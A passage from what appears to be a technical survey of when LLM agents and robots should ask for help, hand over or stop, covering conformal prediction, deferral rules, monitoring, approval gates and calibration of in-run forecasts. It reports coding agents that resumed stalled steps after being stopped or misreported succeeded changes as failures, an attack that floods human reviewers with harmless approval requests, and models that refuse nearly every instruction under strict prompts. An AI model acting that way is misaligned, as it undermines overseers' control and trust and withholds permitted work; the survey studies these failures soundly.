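KnowNo's success rate came within half a percentage point of its target, but the robot was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it acted alone. The guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, which the person's answers raised. The 85% success figure therefore greatly overstates how reliable the robot is when it acts unsupervised. *From Debate to Decision* makes the general point that a set with one option does not guarantee that the option is right.

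The explanations cut needless questions from 51% to 6% under the conformal method. But the results were best without conformal prediction, when the model wrote its own list after reading the explanations. The probabilities of single letters seem to have captured less of the model's information than its written answer did. Having the model write the list comes with no guarantee, and Liang and colleagues describe closing the gap between the two methods as future work.

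*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a robot's language model to produce smaller conformal sets. It reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than its baselines.

### When the guarantee fails

The counting argument assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested a model that had answered alone during calibration but later saw other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage (the rate at which the set contains the right answer) fell from 90% to 74%. On questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the average that an operator would monitor was still 76%.

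A change of data can be even more damaging. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated network-traffic classifiers on one dataset and ran them on another. The prediction sets never contained the right label, even where the model's top guess was right 78% of the time. The models' confidences had dropped below the cut-off, so at least 96% of the sets were empty. An agent that asks for help whenever it does not have exactly one option would hand over almost every case, which would waste people's time but make the problem obvious.

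Even when the data match, the guarantee is an average over tasks. Suppose 80% of an airline's requests are easy, and the prediction sets contain the right action for 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. The average is 86%, which meets an 85% target. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can give an exact guarantee for each request from limited data without strong assumptions. The airline could calibrate simple and complicated bookings separately if it has enough examples of both.

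The right answer must also be among the options. KnowNo's option E covers cases where it isn't, as long as the model gives E enough confidence. Other methods build the list of options by sampling the model repeatedly. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), for example, keeps the answers that recur most often, so it works even if the provider hides token probabilities. But if the right answer is missing from 10% of the sampled lists, no cut-off can raise coverage above 90%. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) therefore treats such guarantees as meaningful only above a minimum error rate. It also keeps cases with missing answers in the calibration data, because removing them would make the calibration examples easier than the real tasks.

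Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, these mistakes can add 6.7 percentage points to the failure rate and lower the guaranteed success rate from 85% to about 78%. The robot's description of the scene also has to be right, since a person cannot choose between two bowls if the camera software detected only one.

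### Adding error rates or calibrating whole sequences

Calibrating whole sequences requires records of the model's confidence at every step of the same task. An airline that buys its fare search from one company and its payment agent from another may have only a separate error rate for each. It can then add the rates to get an upper limit on the chance of any error. If each of three steps misses the right option at most 3.3% of the time, the chance that at least one does is at most 10%. This rule, known as the union bound or Bonferroni correction, holds regardless of how the steps depend on one another.

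The rule requires more calibration data as tasks get longer. With 20 steps and a total error rate of 10%, each step may miss only 0.5% of the time, so a finite threshold for each step requires at least 199 calibration examples. Calibrating on whole sequences at 10% requires at least 9, though a reliable threshold requires far more in both cases.

The sum of the error rates is also too pessimistic when steps tend to fail on the same cases. Li measured this effect on agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. With a target of 90%, adding the error rates gave an average coverage of 92.7%, so the sum was only slightly too cautious. Directly measuring how often either step failed gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the sum when the sample was large enough, but a worse bound than the sum when the sample was smaller.

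*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates on the highest score among all the stages of a system. Kotte presents this as new, but it is the same as calibrating on the lowest confidence, as KnowNo does, because the score is one minus the confidence. The test system found names in news articles, matched them to database entries and assigned them types. The table shows the percentage of cases in which all three stages passed.

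| Target | Each stage calibrated alone | Error rates added | Highest score (PASC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| 90% | 86.5 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| 80% | 65.7 | 88.7 | 76.6 |

As expected, separate calibration falls short of every target. But a looser cut-off would raise any method's figure, so PASC's 96.4% at a target of 90% is not the advantage Kotte takes it for. PASC also missed its own target at 80%. The scores measure the model's confidence in its own prediction instead of in the right answer, so a confident but wrong prediction could pass. The calibration and test articles may also have differed, since reshuffling them raised the first stage's coverage from 86.0% to 90.2% at the 90% target. The mathematics holds for agents too, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

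Conformal sets can also help after a run has failed. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses them to find a stretch of consecutive steps that has a chosen probability of containing the decisive error. The operator can then return the agent to its state before that stretch if its actions are reversible.

### Checking after every step

An operator who wants to stop a run as soon as it seems likely to fail has to check it after every step, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% per step, 20 independent checks will interrupt 64% of the runs that would have succeeded.

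Statisticians solve this with an imaginary bet. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes the evidence as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the run will fail, at odds that give no profit on average if the run is going to succeed. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich:

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{t} W_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\le\alpha$$

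$W_t$ is the wealth after step $t$, and the left side is the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the operator stops the run when the wealth reaches 20.

For example, suppose a second model checks each step. It marks 20% of steps as doubtful in successful runs and 60% in failing ones, regardless of its earlier marks. A doubtful mark multiplies the wealth by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and any other step multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three doubtful marks in a row bring the wealth to 27 and stop the run. At most 5% of successful runs ever reach 20, however long they last and however often the operator checks. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same inequality to decide when a model can stop reasoning.

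In practice nobody knows these percentages exactly, and errors in them make the bet unfair. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the wealth from a verifier's scores and then corrects for estimation errors. It records the highest wealth each successful calibration run reached, and sets the alarm at a level few of those runs exceeded. As in KnowNo, the worst moment of a run becomes its score. With the paper's settings, a false alarm rate of 10% requires at least 49 successful runs. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) applies the same idea to detecting AI-generated video, and warns that setting a separate threshold for each moment does not control the overall rate.

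Sadhuka and colleagues tested *E-valuator* on two tool-using agents and a reasoning model. These are the results on HotpotQA with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Ville's inequality with estimated wealth | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated on its worst moment | 12% | 36% |
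| *E-valuator* | 31% | 78% |

*E-valuator* caught the most failures among the methods that kept to the limit, but an airline could hardly accept an agent that abandons 31% of the rebookings that would have succeeded. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, early stopping saved 16% of the tokens but lowered the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%.

Tests of this kind can also mislead when the evidence is repeated samples from one model. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) shows that such samples are correlated, so a test that assumes they are independent can certify more reliability than the model has.

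### Robots that rarely ask on their own

Conformal methods impose a rule about when to ask for help, and without such a rule current models seldom ask. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six models that plan for robots 6,069 instructions about 1,250 photographs. Every instruction called for abstention, which means asking for clarification or admitting uncertainty instead of acting. For example, some instructions referred to objects that were not there, and others were physically impossible.

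The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. The models did best when the object was missing (41.3% on average) and worst when several objects fitted the description (2.6%), the situation KnowNo was built for. GPT-5.4's most common error was to pick one of the possible objects without asking. Giving GPT-5.4 models more time to reason made them abstain less, perhaps because they used the extra time to find workarounds.

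A different prompt changed this behaviour dramatically. The table shows how often two models abstained on 1,000 of the instructions.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With examples of abstention | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With an explicit rule to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models therefore either recognised most of these problems or were just hesitant in general. The benchmark cannot distinguish the two, because a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%. Real requests include both clear and ambiguous ones. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reviewed 500 questions that people had asked about videos of indoor scenes and judged about 32% too ambiguous to answer. A robot with the stricter prompt might also question many of the rest, as KnowNo did with half of the clear tasks in Liang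 and colleagues' test.

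## Deciding when to pause, ask or hand over

KnowNo asks for help whenever more than one option remains, regardless of how much harm a wrong choice would do. An airline has to weigh that harm against the burden of asking. Over a long task, it also matters whether help would still work.

### The simplest rule

Suppose an action is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong action loses $L$, and asking costs $c$. Acting loses $pL$ on average. If asking always prevents the mistake, the agent should ask when

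$$pL>c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{L}$$

Lin and colleagues trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. In Chow's version, every error loses 1 and abstaining loses $\lambda$, so a classifier should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability of at least $1-\lambda$. An agent's errors differ much more in how much they cost:

| Action | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
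|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a free hold on a seat | 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 | Act |
| Pay for a non-refundable ticket | 20% | 100 | 20 | 2 | Ask |

The agent is equally unsure about both actions, so no single confidence threshold is right for both. The correct thresholds are a 40% chance of error for the hold and 2% for the payment. Subramani and colleagues' threshold for tool calls follows the same logic.

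A threshold as low as 2% requires accurate probabilities. If an agent estimates its chance of error at 1% when it is actually 5%, it will pay without asking, and its expected loss will be 5 instead of 2.

### When the helper can also be wrong

Chow's rule treats help as having a fixed cost and a certain result. A later framework, learning to defer, includes the helper's own mistakes. If the agent is wrong with probability $p_a$ and the helper with probability $p_h$, handing over makes sense when

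$$(p_a-p_h)L>c$$

With a loss of 100 and a cost of 2, three decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Agent's chance of error | Clerk's chance of error | Net gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a storm close the airport on Saturday? | 40% | 39% | −1 |
| Does this fare allow a change? | 15% | 1% | +12 |
| Which airport code is Boston's? | 1% | 1% | −2 |

The agent is least certain about the storm, but the clerk can't predict the weather either, so the agent should hand the clerk the question about the fare instead.

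Training a system to make this choice is harder than it looks from the formula. According to Lin and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common training objectives based on confidence may fail to find the best combination of predictor and deferral rule, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag instead treated "defer" as one more possible answer and trained the model to choose among all of them.

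The right helper depends on what the agent lacks. Four kinds of help are easy to confuse:

| Kind of help | What it provides | Example | Who continues the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the request | What the customer wants | "Saturday or Sunday?" | The agent |
| Checking a fact | Information about the world | Looking up the fare rules | The agent |
| Seeking approval | A chance to stop a mistake | "Shall I pay $240 for this flight?" | The agent, if the person agrees |
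| Handing over | A different decision-maker | Passing the booking to a clerk | The clerk |

The agent has to ask the customer which day they meant, because no database lookup can reveal it, but a customer asked about fare rules may just guess. Asking a person to approve an action helps only if they notice the mistake. If a reviewer catches half of the agent's errors, requiring approval for the payment in the first table reduces the expected loss by 10, not 20. Approval is still worth a cost of 2, but handing the booking to a clerk who is wrong 1% of the time would reduce the expected loss by 19.

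### Risk and the benefit of intervening

Over a trajectory, even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure can lead to the wrong decision. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose estimating how much an intervention would change the result. The advantage of intervention $i$ at history $h_t$ is

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid i,h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h_t]$$

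where the utility $U$ includes both the outcome of the task and the cost of the intervention.

Suppose an agent is handling two rebookings, each with an 80% chance of failure if it continues. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing over to a clerk subtracts 0.05. In the first rebooking, the agent has misread a fare rule, and a clerk would succeed 90% of the time. In the second, almost no seats are left, and a clerk would do no better than the agent.

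| Problem | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread fare rule | −0.60 | +0.75 | 0 | Hand over |
| Almost no seats | −0.60 | −0.65 | 0 | Quit |

A rule based only on risk must treat these two cases the same way. Recalibrating the risk estimate doesn't help, because both cases would get the same new estimate. Lin and colleagues note that a risk threshold is optimal if the advantage always rises with risk. That holds when the only alternative is to quit for a fixed payoff, but it can fail when some errors are easier to repair than others.

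### Estimating the advantage

Ordinary logs record only what happened after the action the agent took, so they don't show what would have happened if it had handed over instead. Zhang and colleagues replayed a run to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original, and then separately tried continuing, handing over and quitting from that point. They used the results to train a controller that chooses among these options based only on the history so far, without trying any of them. An airline, for example, would need a simulator to produce the training data but not to use the trained controller.

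The main test used ALFWorld. The agents were small Qwen and Llama models, and the helper was an expert with perfect knowledge of the task. Zhang and colleagues tested what the controller needs to predict by changing only the quantity it learned and keeping its inputs and learning method fixed. Regret is the average shortfall from the best of the three options.

| What the controller learned to predict | Regret |
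|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 |
| The utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| The advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether a handover would succeed | 0.124 |
| The utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| The utilities of both continuing and handing over | 0.069 |

Almost all the improvement came from learning about the handover. The advantage of handing over rather than continuing was not the best single target, because it does not indicate when to quit. If continuing is worth −0.6 and handing over −0.3, the advantage is positive, but quitting is better than either.

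In one comparison, a controller that relied on predicted failure did badly even though its predictions were reasonable, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. Among the states with the highest predicted risk of failure, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibrating a separate confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318.

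A perfect expert makes handovers look unusually attractive, so a second test used GPT-5.4 as the helper on 300 new ALFWorld tasks.

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The trained controller completed more tasks with fewer handovers. But with a failure losing as much as a success earned, its average utility was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting every task at the start. The rule based on predicted failure did about 0.14 worse than quitting. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of better handovers from that of knowing when to quit.

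The gains were much smaller where the helper was weak. On school mathematics and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again. The trained controller cut regret by 0.029 on mathematics and 0.019 on HotpotQA, though the interval for HotpotQA included zero.

### Interventions that spoil good runs

An intervention can also disrupt an agent that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies a second model that watches an agent and steps in when it predicts failure. The table shows the effect of stepping in on every run, assuming that this rescues 20% of failing runs and ruins 10% of successful ones.

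| Agent's failure rate | Runs rescued | Runs ruined | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 4% | +8 points |
| 30% | 6% | 7% | −1 point |

The same policy therefore helps a weak agent and slightly harms a better one. With perfect predictions, the monitor would never interrupt a good run but would still rescue only a fifth of the bad ones. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, even perfect prediction would have raised success by at most 4 to 8 percentage points. Enlarging the monitor from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters did not improve its predictions. Where interruptions do more harm than good, the researchers recommend letting runs finish and choosing among the results, which again requires a simulator.

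### When to ask

Waiting can make a question unnecessary, but it can also make the answer useless. Lin and colleagues describe this as an optimal-stopping problem. At each step, the agent compares the value of asking now with the value of taking another step and deciding again:

$$V(h_t)=\max\big\{Q_{\text{ask}}(h_t),\ \mathbb{E}[V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t]\big\}$$

Suppose a customer is equally likely to want to travel on Saturday or Sunday. Asking which day counts as a loss of 2, and paying for the wrong day counts as a loss of 100. A free fare search has an even chance of settling the question, because one of the days may be sold out. Searching first and asking only if the doubt remains has an expected loss of 1, compared with 2 for asking immediately. The agent should therefore search, then ask if necessary before paying. But if the search had a 3% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100,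 the expected loss from searching first would rise to about 4, and the agent should ask first.

Intervention advantage, as Zhang and colleagues measured it, leaves out the value of waiting, because once their agent chose to continue, it ran to the end without another chance to get help. In the fare example, an agent that never asks pays for the wrong day a quarter of the time and loses 25 on average, so asking immediately has an advantage of 23. The agent should therefore ask at some point, but not necessarily before the search.

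*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a controller that checks at several points whether to trigger a recovery step. It does so at the first point where an error and a failure are both likely enough and the estimated benefit is high enough. It estimates the benefit by comparing recovery now with no recovery now or later, so it can act too soon. A minimum delay and thresholds chosen on practice tasks may partly correct for this.

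An agent's own uncertainty may also rise too late. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) paired a cheap model with an expensive one. The cheap model proposes each action, and if the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens exceeds a threshold, the expensive model chooses the action instead. They set the threshold to allow about five calls to the expensive model per task, or roughly 15% of steps. The table shows results on 400 ALFWorld tasks.

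| Agent | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | $14 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45 |

The combination matched GPT-5.2 at about a third of the cost. But calling GPT-5.2 at random steps gave 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, so using the uncertainty signal to choose the steps added only 3.8 points.

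Most of the calls for help came late in the task. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming more uncertain as it continued down a bad path. Late help can still work in a simulated kitchen, where the agent can put a wrong object back. In an airline task, the warning needs to come before the payment, when the small model may still be confident.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested timing more directly by supplying missing information at different points in a run. When the agent lacked a goal or constraint critical to the outcome, the latest point at which the information significantly improved success was 30% of the way through. Supplying other kinds of missing information made no significant difference at any point tested, though the test was strict and could have missed small benefits.

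### Ask or assume

Coding agents face the same choice when a programmer's instructions leave something out. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) compares a single agent with a multi-agent system designed to notice missing information. The multi-agent system solved 69.4% of the underspecified tasks, compared with 61.2% for the single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones. Edwards and Schuster interpret this as well-calibrated uncertainty, but although it is a good sign, it doesn't show calibration in the strict sense.

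A later paper, *CONTRA* (2026), reports that this approach often misses necessary questions because it leaves the decision to the model. CONTRA first looks broadly for possible questions and then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it scored higher than the method of Edwards and Schuster with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands when they used the same model.

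Another way to choose a question is by its expected information gain, as in Uncertainty of Thoughts. For a user's goal $G$ and the answer $A$ to question $Q$ in context $x$, the general formula is

$$I(G;A\mid Q,x)=\mathbb{E}_A\big[H(G\mid x)-H(G\mid x,Q,A)\big]$$

A customer's possible goals and replies are too varied to calculate this exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* therefore uses a substitute during training, when the true goal is known. It measures how much the question and answer increase the probability the model assigns to the text of that goal. The reward is positive if the exchange helps, negative if it distracts, and zero if there is no exchange. The simulated customer reveals information only in reply to specific questions, so the model can't earn a reward by asking "Can you tell me more?"

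The paper trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on retail tasks from τ-bench. The model then asked questions on behalf of five agents in 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Who asks the questions | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained 1.7B model | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

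The untrained model asked more than twice as many questions, and success fell slightly. More questions can help up to a point. When the paper varied one agent's question limit, success rose from about 15% to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell.

The gains are small partly because most failures had other causes. One of the five agents, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of the tasks without clarification, 17.8% with the trained model asking questions, and only 18% when it received the customer's full request from the start. On the airline tasks, scores were 1.3 points higher with clarification than with the full request. The paper attributes this to receiving information in stages, but 1.3 points is less than one task out of 50.

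### Scoring the decision to ask

Researchers usually test whether agents ask at the right time by removing information from some tasks and checking whether the agents notice. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* did this for half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld. A shopping request might omit the product's colour, and "put a mug in the cabinet" might become "put a mug somewhere". The unchanged half penalizes agents that always ask. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long office and programming tasks and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user.

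Instructions can strongly affect the results. LHAW tells agents to use the tool for any missing details, and *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, tells them to ask about ambiguous instructions. In the robot study by Yeke and colleagues, a similar rule made models abstain far more often. So a good score on LHAW or ClarEval doesn't show that an agent would ask without being told to.

Several benchmarks summarize the questions with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of questions that were necessary) with recall (the share of necessary questions that the agent asked). It is twice their product divided by their sum. Take a booking with four missing details:

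| Agent | Questions asked | Necessary ones | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious with questions | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 106 |
| Asks freely | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 20 |

The last column assumes a penalty of 2 for each question and 100 for each missed detail. With these penalties, the agent with the much better F1 score does over five times as much harm. If the penalty for a missed detail were only 5, the first agent's total would be 11 and it would be the better choice. A benchmark for an airline would need to weight each detail by how much harm results if the agent gets it wrong.

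*HiL Bench* found three common patterns among agents that needed help. Some were confident in wrong beliefs and never noticed a gap in their knowledge. Others noticed their uncertainty but still made the error, and a third group asked broad, imprecise questions. Better uncertainty estimates would mainly help the first group, since the second had already detected its uncertainty. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the F1 score of its questions improved its requests for help and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of tasks.

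### Approval in practice

In deployed agents, the usual safeguard is an approval gate, which pauses risky actions such as shell commands, file edits and software releases until a person agrees. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the hard part is deciding which actions to stop. People disagree about what is risky, and reviewers get tired. Sending them too many requests can therefore make the system less safe, as in this invented example with 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful:

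| | Selective gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent for approval | 50 | 400 |
| Harmful actions among them | 16 | 20 |
| Share of those that the reviewer catches | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 5.6 | 10 |

The strict gate flags every harmful action, yet the reviewer lets nearly twice as many through. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before a harmful one. Each request makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones, so the penalty for asking in Chow's rule isn't fixed.

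Developers can reduce requests by restricting the agent's permissions in advance. For example, an airline could let its agent search and hold seats freely but give it no access to refunds. Lin and colleagues point out that such limits can contain the worst harm even when the agent's confidence is inaccurate. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses the term "steering" for setting such conditions before the work starts. It describes steering, monitoring during the work and audits afterwards as all necessary, because each has its own limits. Reviewers also need to understand what the agent can do and see enough of its actions to step in in time.

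Stopping an agent, even at the right time, does not always return control to the person. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined public reports of incidents with coding agents. In some, the agent went back to the same stalled step after being stopped, or a scheduled task kept running past its limit. In others, the interface showed an error for a change that had succeeded. Public reports can't show how common such failures are. If an airline's agent reports that a payment failed when it actually went through, a clerk who takes over may charge the customer twice. The paper recommends that agents separate completed actions from cancelled ones and mark retries so that they cannot repeat a change. When a system blocks an action that the user wanted, it should explain why and let the user approve only that action.

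## Testing confidence estimates over long trajectories

A controller that decides when an agent should ask for help or hand over the task needs forecasts that are accurate during the run, before, for example, a payment goes through. Most of the tests described so far score only one forecast per run, often one made after the run has ended. A method can do well on such a test and still be badly wrong at the step where the agent should have stopped.

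### What a valid test needs

A valid test records the agent's forecast at several checkpoints in each run and compares each forecast with the final outcome. The evaluator must choose the checkpoints by a rule that ignores the forecasts, such as "every step". The forecasts must also not influence the run during the test.

A run has only one outcome, however many forecasts the agent makes. If 100 runs last 50 steps each, the test has 5,000 forecasts but only 100 outcomes. If half the runs succeed, the measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, but treating the 5,000 forecasts as independent would give 0.7 points. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole trajectories, or whole tasks if the agent attempted each task several times. Anything fitted to the data, such as a recalibration curve, needs refitting on every resample. In the main experiment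 by Lin and colleagues, refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the fitted forecasts.

The forecast also has to beat a simple rule that uses only what is known at the time. The obvious one is the step-index baseline, which uses past runs to estimate how often an agent succeeds if it is still working at step 5, 20 or 40. An agent still searching for flights at step 40 is probably stuck, so the step count can help predict failure, and tracking it takes almost no computation.

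### How the final length gives away the outcome

If successful rebookings take 5 to 20 steps and failed ones always run to a limit of 30, a run's final length reveals whether it failed. The agent can't know that length at step 1, so a baseline that includes it predicts failure from information the agent doesn't have.

Lin and colleagues measured this leak on 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps per question. The agent answered 77% of questions correctly when it finished in three steps, but only 13% when it reached the limit. Adding the final length to the step index raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. The leak is far larger in ALFWorld, where failures tend to use up all 50 steps. For one model, adding the final length cut the baseline's Brier score from 0.168 to nearly zero.

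Plotting confidence against the fraction of the run completed has a similar problem, because a run's length isn't known until it ends, and step 10 could be halfway through or near the start. This kind of plot can also reverse a result. On HotpotQA, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. That quarter included only the 55 runs with four or more steps, about two thirds of which failed. Shorter runs have no checkpoint that early, since the first step of a three-step run is already a third of the way through.

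### The checkpoint calibration error

Lin and colleagues propose a version of ECE for forecasts made during a run, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pools the forecasts from all checkpoints of all runs and bins them as ordinary ECE does:

$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar r_m\big|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of forecasts, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\bar r_m$ is the average forecast in that bin, and $\bar y_m$ is the share of the bin's forecasts that came from runs that eventually succeeded.

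Pooling forecasts from different steps can hide large errors. For example, suppose an agent attempts 100 rebookings, of which 60 succeed, and forecasts a 0.5 chance of success at both step 1 and step 10. If 40 of the successful runs finish before step 10, only 20 of the remaining 60 will succeed. The pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated because 80 of the 160 come from successful runs, but the actual success rate is 60% at step 1 and about 33% at step 10.

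| Checkpoints | Forecasts | From successful runs | Success rate | Average forecast | Forecast minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Step 10 | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Both | 160 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The pooled error is zero, although the agent is too pessimistic at the start and too optimistic later, when a warning would matter most. To expose this, Lin and colleagues also compute the error separately for each step or group of steps. They report the unweighted average of these errors and the largest one, which are 0.13 and 0.17 in the example.

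The worst step's error can be large by chance if the group of checkpoints at that step is small. In simulations of a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, with the same checkpoints as the HotpotQA test, the worst step's error was typically 2.2 times the pooled error. The real agent's ratio of 2.3 is therefore not evidence of a problem at particular steps.

The signed gap, in the last column of the table, is more informative. It is the average forecast at a step minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step. It shows the direction of the error, and it needs fewer runs than a binned error.

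Long runs also carry more weight in a pooled score. In an ALFWorld test with Llama-3.1-8B, 32% of the runs succeeded, but only 11% of the forecasts came from successful runs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend a second version of the score in which every run counts equally.

### Forecasts on HotpotQA

In the HotpotQA experiment, Qwen2.5-32B could search for an article or give its final answer. At each step it also stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The 300 runs produced 954 checkpoints, and 65.7% of the answers were correct.

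| Step | Runs | Success rate | Average forecast | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 66% | 49% | −0.166 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 66% | 63% | −0.025 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 68% | 84% | +0.163 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 35% | 62% | +0.278 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 28% | 56% | +0.283 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 13% | 45% | +0.320 | +0.41 |

Over all checkpoints, the average forecast was 64% and the average outcome was 63%, so the overall averages don't show the drift. The pooled TC-ECE was 0.125. Recalibrating with a single curve for all steps cut it to 0.028 but widened the gaps at steps 5 and 6. Because that curve takes only the forecast as input, it applies the same correction to a 0.6 at step 1 and a 0.6 at step 5. A separate curve for each step could correct both, but only 15 runs reached step 6, which leaves little data for fitting that step's curve.

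The next table compares the stated forecasts with three alternatives.

| Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step index only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

None of these forecasts is very useful. A constant forecast of 63% would have a Brier score of 0.234, better than the stated forecasts and only slightly worse than the others. The stated forecasts ranked runs a little better than the step index did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons Lin and colleagues made.

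Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than Qwen2.5-32B, answered 71.7% of the same questions correctly, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. It was overconfident at every step. Its forecasts ranked runs better than the step index, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because nearly all of Gemini's runs were equally short.

### Forecasts over 50 steps

HotpotQA runs are too short to reveal much about long tasks, so Lin and colleagues also scored the forecasts from their ALFWorld episodes, the same ones in which the agents made their first errors early and with high confidence.

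| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Signed gap, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Brier score, stated forecasts | 0.300 | 0.595 |
| Brier score, step index | 0.168 | 0.089 |
| AUROC, stated forecasts | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC, product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| AUROC, step index | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Step count outperformed the model's stated confidence on every measure. The product of step confidences also ranked runs fairly well, but it shrinks with every step and so partly reflects the number of steps. Recalibrating Llama's stated forecasts brought their pooled error below 0.001 by making them nearly constant at 11%, which does not help identify which episodes will fail.

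However, the step index gives all runs at the same step the same forecast, so a monitor cannot use it to choose which of them to stop. Its AUROC of 0.755 comes entirely from comparing early steps with late ones, and the late steps mostly belong to failing runs.

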